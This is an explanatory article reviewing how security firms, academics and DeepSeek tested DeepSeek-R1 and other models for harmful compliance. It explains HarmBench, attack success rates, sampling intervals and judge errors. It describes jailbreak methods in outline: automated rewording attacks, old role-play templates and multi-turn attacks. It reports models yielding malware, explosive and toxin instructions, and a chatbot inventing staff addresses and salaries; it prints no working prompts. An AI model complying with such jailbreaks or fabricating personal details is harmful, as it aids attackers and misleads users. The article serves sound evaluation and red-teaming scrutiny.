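# Third-party safety evaluations of DeepSeek-R1 and other Chinese open-weight models

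## What is being tested when a model's safety is evaluated?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on mathematics, scoring 79.8% against o1's 79.2% on one American high-school competition. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January 2025 and published its weights, the billions of trained numbers that make up the model, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them. R1 is therefore an open-weight model, meaning that people can download it and run it on their own machines. People can use a closed model, such as o1, only through its developer's app or programming interface, or through hosts the developer authorises.

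A week after R1's release, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app had replaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded in Apple's App Store. Security companies, academics and later government institutes tested how easily R1 could be made to help someone do harm, and most found weaker protection than in the leading American closed models. The significance of these findings depends on which copy of the model the testers used, what they asked it and how, and who decided whether an answer was harmful.

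*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the model. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model with 671 billion parameters, and gave it problems with checkable answers. It sampled 16 attempts at each problem, scored them, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. After 10,400 steps of this reinforcement learning, the model was writing long chains of thought in which it checked its work and changed course. Its output also mixed languages and was hard to read, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added example conversations and further rounds of training. The last round rewarded helpful and harmless answers as well as correct ones. Harmlessness was scored by a separate model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used that score only in the final 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because longer training against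 such scores tends to teach a model to exploit the scorer. The finished R1 shows its chain of thought to the user. DeepSeek also used R1's output to train six smaller "distilled" models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and test results for these models are not results for R1.

### Weights, programming interface and app

A tester who reports on "DeepSeek" may have tested the downloaded weights, the company's API or its consumer app, which do not all have the same safeguards.

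*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model-level from system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards include the tendency to refuse some requests, which training puts into the weights. System-level safeguards are the filters and monitors that a host runs around a model, such as a program that checks the user's message before it reaches the model or one that checks the answer before it reaches the user. *HarmBench* also counts a system prompt (standing instructions that a host places ahead of the conversation) as a model-level defence. Someone who runs the weights at home gets the trained refusals but not the host's system prompt or filters. They can also train the weights further until the refusals weaken, a risk that DeepSeek's paper acknowledges.

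The programming interface lets other companies' software send requests to DeepSeek's servers, where DeepSeek can run its own checks. DeepSeek's current manual, *Chat Completions API*, lists a stop code for answers cut off by the content filters, a default level of checks, and an optional stricter setting that reviews both input and output. But the manual covers the models on sale in late 2026, so it is poor evidence of which checks applied to R1 in January 2025. For R1, DeepSeek describes a filter in its "official DeepSeek services" that uses a keyword list to flag exchanges and a second model to review them. It is unclear from that phrase whether the programming interface had the filter or only the app did.

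Outside researchers have documented the app and chat website best. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 politically sensitive questions to DeepSeek's chat site in March 2025, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and recorded the traffic between browser and server. The site was then running DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart. Filters outside the model blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once. Some blocks came before the model had produced anything, some after a web search, and some partway through an answer. When DeepSeek's filter stopped a question at the input stage, the screen showed no warning, so a tester who saw only the screen couldn't tell the block from a refusal by the model.

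Those filters targeted politics, so they provide little evidence of whether the app would stop a request for malware. Political refusals can also occur without a filter. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) investigated them in R1 running locally, where filters on DeepSeek's servers have no effect.

Outsiders never get the bare weights of a closed model. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk and returns an error to customers who repeatedly reach the high levels. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues could not measure how robust Anthropic's and Google's underlying models were, because those companies' interfaces had filters that the researchers could not switch off. To the best of their knowledge, OpenAI's interface had no filters at the time. Comparing a downloaded R1 with a closed model therefore often means comparing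 a bare model with a model plus the safeguards around it. That comparison is reasonable for judging what a would-be criminal can get hold of, but poor for judging how well each company trained its model to refuse.

### Direct requests, jailbreaks and hijacked agents

The simplest test is a direct request, in which the tester plainly asks for something harmful without trying to get around the model's refusals. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks are templates that people wrote by hand and shared online, and others come from programs that reword a request repeatedly until a version works. Using both kinds of test shows how a model responds to casual misusers and to people who work to get past its refusals.

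An AI agent is a model with tools that let it browse, open files or send messages on a user's behalf. Agent hijacking is a separate problem from jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker. In a hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that it acts against its user. A model that refuses every harmful request in a test set could still obey instructions hidden in an email. R1 was not built to work as an agent. DeepSeek's paper lists the model's inability to use tools such as search engines as a limitation, so anyone who tests R1 as an agent has to supply the software that lets it act as one.

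### What HarmBench contains and how it is scored

Many of the tests draw their harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set that Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2024 because earlier studies had all used different requests and scoring. It has 400 text requests and 110 that involve images. The researchers wrote them by hand, guided by a summary of the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and dropped requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. The text requests fall into seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm.

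Half of the 400 requests are "standard" ones of about a sentence. Another 100 are "contextual" and include background material. For example, one supplies a voter's profile and asks for a personalised email that pushes a false claim about election fraud. The contextual requests were included because a search engine can't easily fulfil them. One of the researchers tried 20 of them with Google and could fulfil none, but could fulfil about half of the requests sampled from two older test sets. The remaining 100 requests ask for copyrighted text such as song lyrics and book passages, which is far from what most people picture when they hear that a model failed a safety test.

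A judge, usually another language model, then decides whether each answer counts as harmful. HarmBench's judge is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that the researchers trained for the task, and it agreed with human labels 93% of the time. For copyright requests, a program instead checks whether the model reproduced the protected text. The Llama 2 judge is meant to count an answer as harmful if the model clearly tries to do what was asked, even if the answer includes warnings or broken code, but not if the answer is vague, very short or only discusses the topic. HarmBench therefore mostly measures a model's willingness to comply, so a weak model that writes useless instructions fails just as badly as a strong one that writes good ones.

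Two HarmBench scores may also come from different judges, or from judges that read different parts of a response. When DeepSeek ran the benchmark on R1, it found the Llama judge unreliable and used OpenAI's GPT-4o instead. Without filters, R1 got a safety score of 35.0 out of 100, where higher is safer. With the chain of thought hidden, it scored 58.0. DeepSeek's paper attributes R1's low score to copyright requests, but these make up a quarter of the text requests, so failing all of them would account for only 25 of the 65 points R1 lost.

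### Attack success rate

The usual summary number is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtained a compliant answer:

attack success rate = successes ÷ requests tried

Testers also compute the attack success rate for direct requests, treating a plain request as the weakest possible attack. Mazeika and colleagues reported widely different rates for the same 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, depending on how the requests were made. The model complied with 14 of the 200 standard requests when asked directly, a rate of 7.0%. The rate rose to 81.9% under an automated attack that rewords the requests. Under a collection of hand-written jailbreak templates it was 1.5%, lower than for direct requests.

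All three cases used the same model, underlying requests and judge. The attack's inputs had been developed against GPT-4, a closely related model, before the researchers tried them on GPT-4 Turbo, which partly explains the 81.9%. None of the three figures is a definitive measure of GPT-4 Turbo's safety, and it makes no sense to compare one model's direct-request rate with another model's rate under attack.

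The choice of test can also decide whether two models look alike. DeepSeek wrote 560 test questions in Chinese, translated them into English, and then combined questions from this set with jailbreak templates from a stock of 2,232. On the plain questions, R1 without filters gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time and GPT-4o 22.0%, which is close to a tie. With the jailbreaks, R1 rose to 85.9% and GPT-4o only to 30.4%. (The GPT-4o figures include whatever filters OpenAI was running, so this is again a bare model against a complete service.)

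The attack success rate also depends on what testers count as one try. Cisco, the networking and security company, tested R1 on 50 HarmBench requests soon after the release and reported a success rate of 100%, meaning that its program found a jailbreak for every request. Suppose such a program tries 20 wordings of each request and exactly one of them works. The attack success rate is 100%, although the model refused 95% of the messages it received. The 100% figure is the relevant one for a patient attacker, who needs only one success, but it doesn't show how the model responds when an ordinary user types a harmful question once.

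### Who runs the tests

Security companies were among the first evaluators. Cisco worked with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and spent less than $50 on its assessment. Cisco also sells a product, AI Defense, that uses a similar method, and it recommends in its write-up that businesses buy third-party protection. This commercial interest is a reason to look at the study's design before its headline result, though it doesn't make the result wrong. University groups, like the one at Michigan that studied DeepSeek's chat site, tend to publish more of their method and take longer. Nonprofits often supply the tools. For example, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco led the work on HarmBench. The main US government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

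Developers also test their own models. DeepSeek said more about R1's safety in response to comments from the journal *Nature*'s peer reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A developer has an interest in a good score, but it can also run the same requests with its filters on and off, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

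## What did the first reports on DeepSeek-R1 find?

By 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, five security companies had published tests of R1 or its smaller distilled models. All five got harmful answers. But two of them tested a distilled model instead of R1, and only Cisco and the start-up Enkrypt AI systematically compared R1 with other companies' models. Cisco's 100% for R1 is the best-known result, but two American models came close to it in the same chart.

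### The Cisco and University of Pennsylvania test

Cisco's researchers came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security start-up Cisco bought in October 2024. With colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, they drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and ran an automated jailbreaking program against R1 and five other models. Cisco reported setting the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to 0. This setting makes a test easier to repeat. Software checked the answers for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. The program jailbroke R1 on all 50 requests, and the whole exercise cost less than $50.

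The other models' rates varied widely. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1, had a rate of 26% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed 96% of the time, Gizmodo reported in *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers*. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), a paper the same team released on 4 February, gives rates of 86% for GPT-4o and 64% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its figures for Llama and Claude match those in the press coverage.

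The program broke R1 on all 50 requests, Llama on 48 and GPT-4o on 43. Chance could easily explain the two-request gap between R1 and Llama. The researchers ran Llama, a leading American open-weight model, on a hosting company's servers without Llama Guard, the separate filter that Meta offers, and it did about as badly as R1. The gaps between R1 and both Claude and o1-preview are much larger.

The size of the gap between R1 and o1-preview is uncertain, because the January chart gives o1-preview's attack success rate as 26% and the February paper gives it as 56%. Sabbaghi and colleagues tried several attacks and variants on o1-preview, with success rates from 6% to 56%, but none produced 26%, and they did not explain the difference. At 56%, o1-preview would still do much better than R1, but the gap would shrink from 74 percentage points to 44.

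The paper also describes test conditions that the January write-up left out. OpenAI did not let users set o1's temperature to 0 at the time, so the setting Cisco reported for all the models could not have applied to o1. Gemini and o1 also had moderation filters that did not always block the same prompt consistently. When a filter blocked a prompt, the team tried it up to three times before accepting a refusal. The rates for those two models therefore include the effect of system-level safeguards. Cisco did not specify whether it ran R1's weights or used DeepSeek's API, so it is unclear whether R1's prompts were also filtered.

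Sabbaghi and colleagues took their 50 requests from the "standard" half of HarmBench, which contains no requests for copyrighted text. The January test probably used the same half, since Cisco counted six categories of harm in its sample and HarmBench has seven. If so, requests for copyrighted text can't explain Cisco's result, although DeepSeek used them to explain R1's poor score in its own HarmBench test.

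In the paper's standard configuration, the program can send a model up to 240 prompts for each request. The other models' rates depended heavily on the attack, with GPT-4o's ranging from 28% to 94% and Claude's from 2% to 36%. The team tried only one attack on R1 because it lacked time and resources, so the result doesn't show how R1 would have done against the weaker attacks that Claude mostly withstood.

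Cisco also wrote that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, among which it listed reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test did not examine causes. For that, the researchers would have had to compare versions of one model trained with and without each method, or at least compare R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and they did neither.

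Cisco's results don't fit well with the suggestion that cheap training methods made R1 less safe. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, neither of which is described as cheap to train, did almost as badly as R1, while o1-preview, the other reasoning model in the test, had the lowest attack success rate. Cisco also says DeepSeek used distillation to make its small models from the large one, so it is hard to see how distillation could have weakened the large one. The results would look the same if DeepSeek had put less work into teaching R1 to refuse.

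### The other company tests

KELA, a cybercrime intelligence company, published the earliest of the other four reports, *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025), on 27 January. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*. Qualys, which also sells security software, published its results in a post titled *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025). Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) contains the broadest set of tests.

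| Tester | Model tested | Size of test | Comparison models | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco and University of Pennsylvania | R1 | 50 requests, with repeated tries | o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | 100% of requests |
| Enkrypt AI | R1 | Not given | o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus | 45% for harmful content, 78% for insecure code |
| Qualys (Bachwani) | Distilled model with 8 billion parameters, built on Llama | 885 jailbreak attempts and 891 plain questions | None | 58% of jailbreaks, 61% of plain questions |
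| Unit 42 | One of the largest distilled models | Seven example scenarios, number of attempts not given | None | Not given |
| KELA | R1, at least partly through DeepSeek's chat interface | Not given | ChatGPT, on a few prompts | Not given |

The percentages in the last column are not comparable, because Cisco counted the requests for which its program jailbroke the model at least once, while Qualys's 58% is the share of individual jailbreak attempts that worked.

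**Enkrypt AI** tested R1 for bias, toxic language and dangerous scientific knowledge, as well as harmful content and insecure code. Its headline finding was that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful content. The multiple was 6 for Claude 3 Opus and 2.5 for GPT-4o. Dividing R1's 45% rate by these multiples gives rates of about 4% for o1, 7.5% for Claude 3 Opus and 18% for GPT-4o, so the figure of 11 is large partly because o1 rarely failed.

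R1 produced insecure code 4.5 times as often as o1 but only 1.25 times as often as GPT-4o, which implies that GPT-4o failed about 62% of those tests. R1 gave biased answers in 83% of the bias tests, about as often as GPT-4o and o1 and three times as often as Claude 3 Opus. It produced toxic language in 6.68% of attacks. Enkrypt AI did not publish the number of requests behind these comparisons.

Some of the examples printed in Enkrypt AI's full report are milder than its publicity suggested. The company said in a press release, *DeepSeek R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025), that R1 had drafted a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organisations. The printed answer is an essay about how such groups recruit, presented as a way to help counter them. HarmBench's judge is not supposed to flag answers that only discuss a harmful topic. The company also called R1's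 explanation of how mustard gas damages DNA "a clear biosecurity threat", but the printed answer covers only the chemistry of the damage, not how to make or use the gas.

R1 produced dangerous scientific content in 13% of attacks, twice GPT-4o's rate. According to the full report, the questions covered chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, but the press release describes the content as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

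Qualys tested a model with 8 billion parameters, about one eightieth as many as R1, which Bachwani calls DeepSeek's flagship. The smaller model began as one of Meta's Llama models, so its refusals could come as much from Meta's training as from DeepSeek's. Qualys did not test the original Llama model for comparison.

The model failed slightly more of the plain questions (61%) than of the jailbreaks (58%), although jailbreaks would be expected to cause more failures. A likely reason is that the plain questions covered 16 categories, including factual inconsistencies, legal information and users' overreliance on AI, as well as violence and illegal activities. A model can fail many of these questions without helping anyone commit a crime. The model tested did worst in the misalignment category, meaning departures from intended behaviour, and best in sexual content. Qualys used its own language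 model to judge the responses.

Unit 42's researchers used three multi-turn jailbreaks, two of which they had already used successfully on other companies' models. They got material on malware, phishing emails, drug production and an incendiary device. Unit 42 reported high bypass rates but gave no number. Some safeguards worked in Unit 42's examples. The model refused a direct request for a phishing email, and its first answer to a request about malware was too general to use, but it gave more specific answers after follow-up prompts. Cisco's later *Proprietary Problems* (2026) reported a 55-percentage-point difference between the success rates of single-message and multi-turn attacks on one model, Gemini 3 Pro, which is a reason not to treat the two kinds of attack as equivalent.

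Unit 42 tested a distilled model and said it had no reason to believe the web-hosted versions would behave differently. But the web-hosted R1 was a different model, and DeepSeek describes a filter on its own services, so there was some reason to expect a difference.

**KELA.** Of the five reports, this one is the most useful on DeepSeek's live service, because KELA ran at least some of its tests through the company's chat interface. KELA got R1 to write malware that steals passwords and card details, and to give instructions for making explosives and toxins. Whatever filters DeepSeek was running did not stop these answers. Some of the jailbreaks were role-play prompts that had worked on GPT-3.5 in 2023. KELA says OpenAI had since made one of them ineffective against GPT-4 and GPT-4o, at least in its original wording. Because such old, public prompts still worked on R1, the report suggests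 that DeepSeek had not trained it thoroughly against known attacks. KELA didn't say how many prompts it tried or how many failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate from its examples.

KELA also argued that R1's visible chain of thought makes the model easier to attack, since an attacker can read it and look for weaknesses. The company showed that the chain of thought could contain harmful code. This is consistent with DeepSeek's own tests, in which R1 scored as safer on HarmBench when its chain of thought was hidden. But neither result shows that reading the chain of thought helps an attacker write a better jailbreak, and KELA did not compare attacks made with and without access to it.

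In one of its few direct comparisons, KELA asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chatbot for the home addresses, phone numbers and salaries of senior OpenAI employees. GPT-4o refused, while DeepSeek's chatbot filled in a table with details that KELA acknowledged appeared to be false. The example shows that the chatbot failed to refuse and tends to invent facts, but not that it leaked private data.

More company tests followed in February. ITPro Today's *DeepSeek AI Fails Multiple Security Tests, Raising Red Flag for Businesses* (2025) reported that the security company AppSOC had run 6,400 tests on a version of R1. HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws* reported that the model failed 91% of the jailbreaking tests and 93% of the tests that asked for malware.

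### What the companies published and what they sell

The companies had good reason to withhold some material, since criminals can use a working jailbreak or malware script. Unit 42 blacked out parts of its screenshots. Cisco published success rates, with a breakdown by type of harm, but no examples of R1's answers. Commenters on the post asked for examples and enough detail to repeat the test. Sabbaghi and colleagues supplied much of that detail four days later, when they released their code and the instructions they had given the judge.

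Enkrypt AI, Unit 42 and KELA also left out some or all of these details: the number of requests, the number of failed attempts and how the tester reached the model. Without them, readers can't tell whether a striking example was typical or the best of a hundred tries. Safety doesn't explain these omissions, because publishing the details would not help an attacker.

All five companies also sell products or services for the problem they described. Cisco launched AI Defense on 15 January 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *New Cisco AI Defense solution safeguards AI applications and data*, 2025), 16 days before it published the R1 results. Qualys ran its tests with its newly launched product, TotalAI, and ended its post by offering a 30-day trial. KELA offered a free trial of its testing platform, AiFort. Palo Alto Networks promoted its security products and a paid assessment, and Enkrypt AI sells software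 that filters what models receive and produce.

A company that sells protection for every model gains when all models look unsafe, so this commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the high absolute rates than to doubt R1's place in the ranking. Cisco's chart, for example, made R1 look bad, but it made Llama and GPT-4o look nearly as bad, and Cisco's customers use those models too. The commercial interest may have had more influence on what the companies emphasised. Enkrypt AI put the multiple of 11 in its headline, while the multiple of 2.5 for GPT-4o appears only in the full report.

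### How the press reported the results

Journalists were already covering DeepSeek as a business and national security story when the tests came out. On 29 January, *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation* (Meyer, 2025), in Fortune, reported KELA's jailbreaks alongside two other findings. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, had found that DeepSeek's chatbot gave inaccurate answers or none to 83% of the news-related questions it was asked. The security company Wiz had found a DeepSeek database open to the public. Together with KELA's results, these findings made a single story about an unsafe Chinese product, although neither concerns whether a model refuses harmful requests. The article also reported that the US Navy had told its members not to use DeepSeek.

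Coverage of Cisco's test mostly contrasted R1 with the models that did best. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, gave only o1-preview's 26% for comparison. Capacity Media added Claude's 36% but left out Llama and GPT-4o. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* named every model but gave only a range of rates, from 36% to 96%. Gizmodo reported Llama's 96%, but its headline gave only DeepSeek an F. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* also reported Llama's rate, and listed a rate of 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that doesn't exist. *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its Safety and Security*, from the customer service trade site CX Today, stated most clearly that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o.

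Several reports also misdescribed the test, which used 50 harmful requests and let the program try many jailbreaks on each. Dyos wrote that the researchers had used 50 common jailbreak prompts, and SecurityWeek wrote that every jailbreak attempt had succeeded. Cisco's own statement that R1 had "failed to block a single harmful prompt" encouraged these mistakes. Capacity Media dropped Cisco's "may have" and reported that the researchers argued a small training budget had compromised R1's safety.

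Enkrypt AI's 11-fold figure, which compared R1 with o1, changed in a similar way. TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots*, applied it to chatbots in general.

Some commentators took R1's weak safeguards as a sign of a national strategy. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts Western companies that build secure systems with a Chinese approach that gives up protections to satisfy the Communist Party's desire for speed and influence. None of the five company tests examined DeepSeek's motives, and Llama's 96% attack success rate doesn't fit well with such a clear division between Western and Chinese developers.

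## How far can an attack success rate be trusted?

An attack success rate is an estimate, and several unrelated things can distort it. The tester may have used too few requests, or requests that few people would call dangerous. The tester may also have made more attempts per request on one model than on another, and the judge may have counted harmless answers as harmful. The effect of a small sample is the easiest to calculate.

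### What 50 requests can show

Cisco drew its 50 requests at random, so a different draw could have given a different rate. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true rates compatible with the result. The true rate is what the program would score over an endless supply of similar requests.

For a perfect score the calculation is short. If the true rate is p, the chance of 50 successes in a row is p^50. The lower end of the interval is the value of p at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

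p^50 = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929

The result for R1 is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 93% to 100%. The same exact method gives these intervals for R1 and three of the other models:

| Model | Successes in 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 86.3% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 73.3% to 94.2% |
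| o1-preview, February paper | 28 | 56% | 41.3% to 70.0% |
| o1-preview, January chart | 13 | 26% | 14.6% to 40.3% |

These results don't show whether R1 or Llama is easier to break. The program failed on only two requests across both models, both with Llama. If the models were equally easy to break, both failures would involve the same model half the time.

The seven failures with GPT-4o are stronger evidence, because seven failures would all occur with the same model by chance only one time in 64. GPT-4o therefore probably resisted the program slightly better than R1, even though their intervals overlap a little. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be chance, whichever of the two o1-preview figures is right.

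Success rates for individual types of harm are based on very few requests. Cisco's 50 requests fell into six categories, with about eight in each on average, and eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 63%.

A common shortcut for calculating these intervals also fails for results like R1's, because it estimates the margin of error from the observed rate and gives a margin of zero at 100%. Cisco used the shortcut in *Proprietary Problems*, its 2026 report on closed models, but each model received 2,006 single-message prompts, and the largest margin was 2.11 percentage points. Most cells in the report's grid of results by model and category contain five attacks, and Cisco warns readers not to treat those results as precise.

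### Song lyrics and other doubtful requests

A larger sample doesn't make an attack success rate more trustworthy if the requests are the wrong ones. DeepSeek raised a similar objection when it blamed R1's low HarmBench score on copyright requests. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the example of a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 did not refuse.

If DeepSeek used all 400 text requests, R1's score of 35 means it failed 260 of them. At most 100 of those failures were on copyright requests, so it failed at least 160 of the other 300, or 53%.

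Qwen2.5 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 83 in DeepSeek's test, 48 points above R1. Even if Qwen2.5 had refused every request for copyrighted lyrics and book passages and R1 had refused none, those requests would explain only 25 of the 48 points.

DeepSeek's choice of judge may have made the lyrics problem look bigger than it would have under HarmBench's standard rules. Mazeika and colleagues found relatively low attack success rates on copyright requests because HarmBench's text-matching program is strict. DeepSeek did not specify whether it kept that program when it switched to GPT-4o as judge. If GPT-4o judged the lyrics, those that R1 got mostly wrong could still have counted as unsafe.

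None of this can explain Cisco's 100%, because the rate would still be 100% after removing any requests for lyrics. The sample probably contained none. Dyos did not list copyright among the kinds of harmful answer, and a random draw of 50 from all 400 requests would miss every copyright request less than one time in a million, so the researchers almost certainly excluded them before sampling.

Other lists contain requests that are less clearly harmful than asking for song lyrics. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 "harmful" prompts from a large published comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The comparison had reported success rates of over 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the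 ten prompts in that category, one would clearly break the policy if answered, two clearly would not, and seven were borderline.

A tester could also raise or lower the average success rate substantially by changing the mix of topics. Across the 15 models in *Proprietary Problems*, multi-turn attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time for bomb threats and 61.3% for murder. Cisco chose its prompts partly because they tended to succeed, and it cautions that the rates do not estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

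### How hard the attacker tries

Some testers use a fixed set of attacks, as DeepSeek did when it combined its test questions with jailbreak templates. Other testers can easily repeat a fixed attack, but developers can also train their models to refuse the templates in circulation, which may leave the models just as vulnerable to new ones. An adaptive attack, like Cisco's, changes its wording in response to the model's answers. This is closer to what a determined person would do, but the result depends heavily on how long testers let the attack run.

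If each try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

The program in the February paper by Cisco's researchers could send up to 240 prompts per request. By the formula, a model that complied with just 1% of messages would have an attack success rate of 91% after 240 tries. To reach 93%, the bottom of R1's interval, the model would have to comply with only about one message in 90. Real adaptive attacks don't fit the formula exactly, since they adjust after failed tries and some requests are harder than others.

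Repeated tries distort Cisco's ranking less, because the other models faced the same kind of search. The serious mistake is comparing a best-of-many rate with a rate from single tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published example in which researchers reported an 89% success rate for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. The new method had 392 chances per request and needed to succeed only once, while the established method was judged on a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

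They also tested how much repetition alone could raise the success rate. In the original study behind the 160 prompts, Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, complied with 31% of them when asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 answers to each prompt, without a jailbreak, and got at least one success for 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of that jailbreak's apparent effect could have come from having many tries.

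### Single messages and conversations

Even when every model faces the same attack, a different kind of attack can put the models in a different order. *Proprietary Problems* has the clearest data on this. Cisco tested the 15 closed models with single messages and with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker adapts over the course of a conversation. It ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. These are the results for seven of the models:

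| Model | Single-message success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off had almost the same attack success rate on single messages, but in multi-turn conversations Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok the highest. Single-message attacks succeeded about one-twelfth as often on GPT-5.4 as on Nova 2 Lite, but multi-turn attacks succeeded three times as often.

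Chance probably doesn't explain reversals this large. If Cisco spread its attacks evenly, each model faced about 466 attacks in 97 conversations. Attacks within a conversation may succeed or fail together, so the effective sample could be closer to 97 than 466. Even then, sampling error would not normally produce a gap as large as the 17 percentage points between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite.

It is less certain that the conversations themselves caused the reversals. Cisco grouped the requests differently in the two tests and did not show that both used the same ones, so some of the change could come from different subject matter. The multi-turn figure is also the share of attacks that succeeded. The share of conversations in which the attacker eventually got an answer would usually be higher, because the average conversation contained almost five attacks.

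The two Grok rows are for the same model, Grok 4.1 Fast, and turning reasoning on halved its multi-turn attack success rate. If a report gives only the model's name, readers can't tell which rate applies.

R1's ranking under one attack may not hold under another. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tried about a dozen jailbreaks in *Illusory Safety*. R1 seemed somewhat less robust than the American closed models they tested, but the differences varied a lot between jailbreaks.

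### Errors by the judge

A judge can flag harmless answers or miss harmful ones, and testers measure these mistakes with precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful, and when it is low, it pushes the attack success rate up. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and low recall pushes the rate down.

Gao's *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four judges on the same 596 human-labelled answers. HarmBench's judge had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it missed few successful attacks but wrongly counted some failed ones. The other three, all general-purpose chat models, had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but recall between 0.06 and 0.65.

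A judge's errors can greatly change the reported rate. Human labellers judged about 45% of the answers harmful. Gao's figures imply that HarmBench's judge would have reported 53%, and the three chat models 36%, 8% and 3%. These chat models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and Gao did not tune the instructions given to them, so they are a poor guide to how GPT-4o performs as a judge. DeepSeek reported that its GPT-4o judge agreed with people more than 95% of the time on a sample of answers to its own safety questions. But GPT-4o was also one of the models being compared, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models can favour their own output when judging.

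*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reached a much bleaker conclusion than Gao. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four open-weight models gave to HarmBench requests, most of them under attack. On a selection of answers that was half harmful and half harmless, automated judges' accuracy was close to chance. HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to direct requests and 58% on another's.

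Much of the difference comes from how they chose the answers. To save effort, they asked people to label only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. Their result applies to contested answers, while Gao's applies to a more ordinary mixture. Judge error will affect a test less if the model mostly refuses outright or mostly complies in full than if it gives many evasive or half-finished answers.

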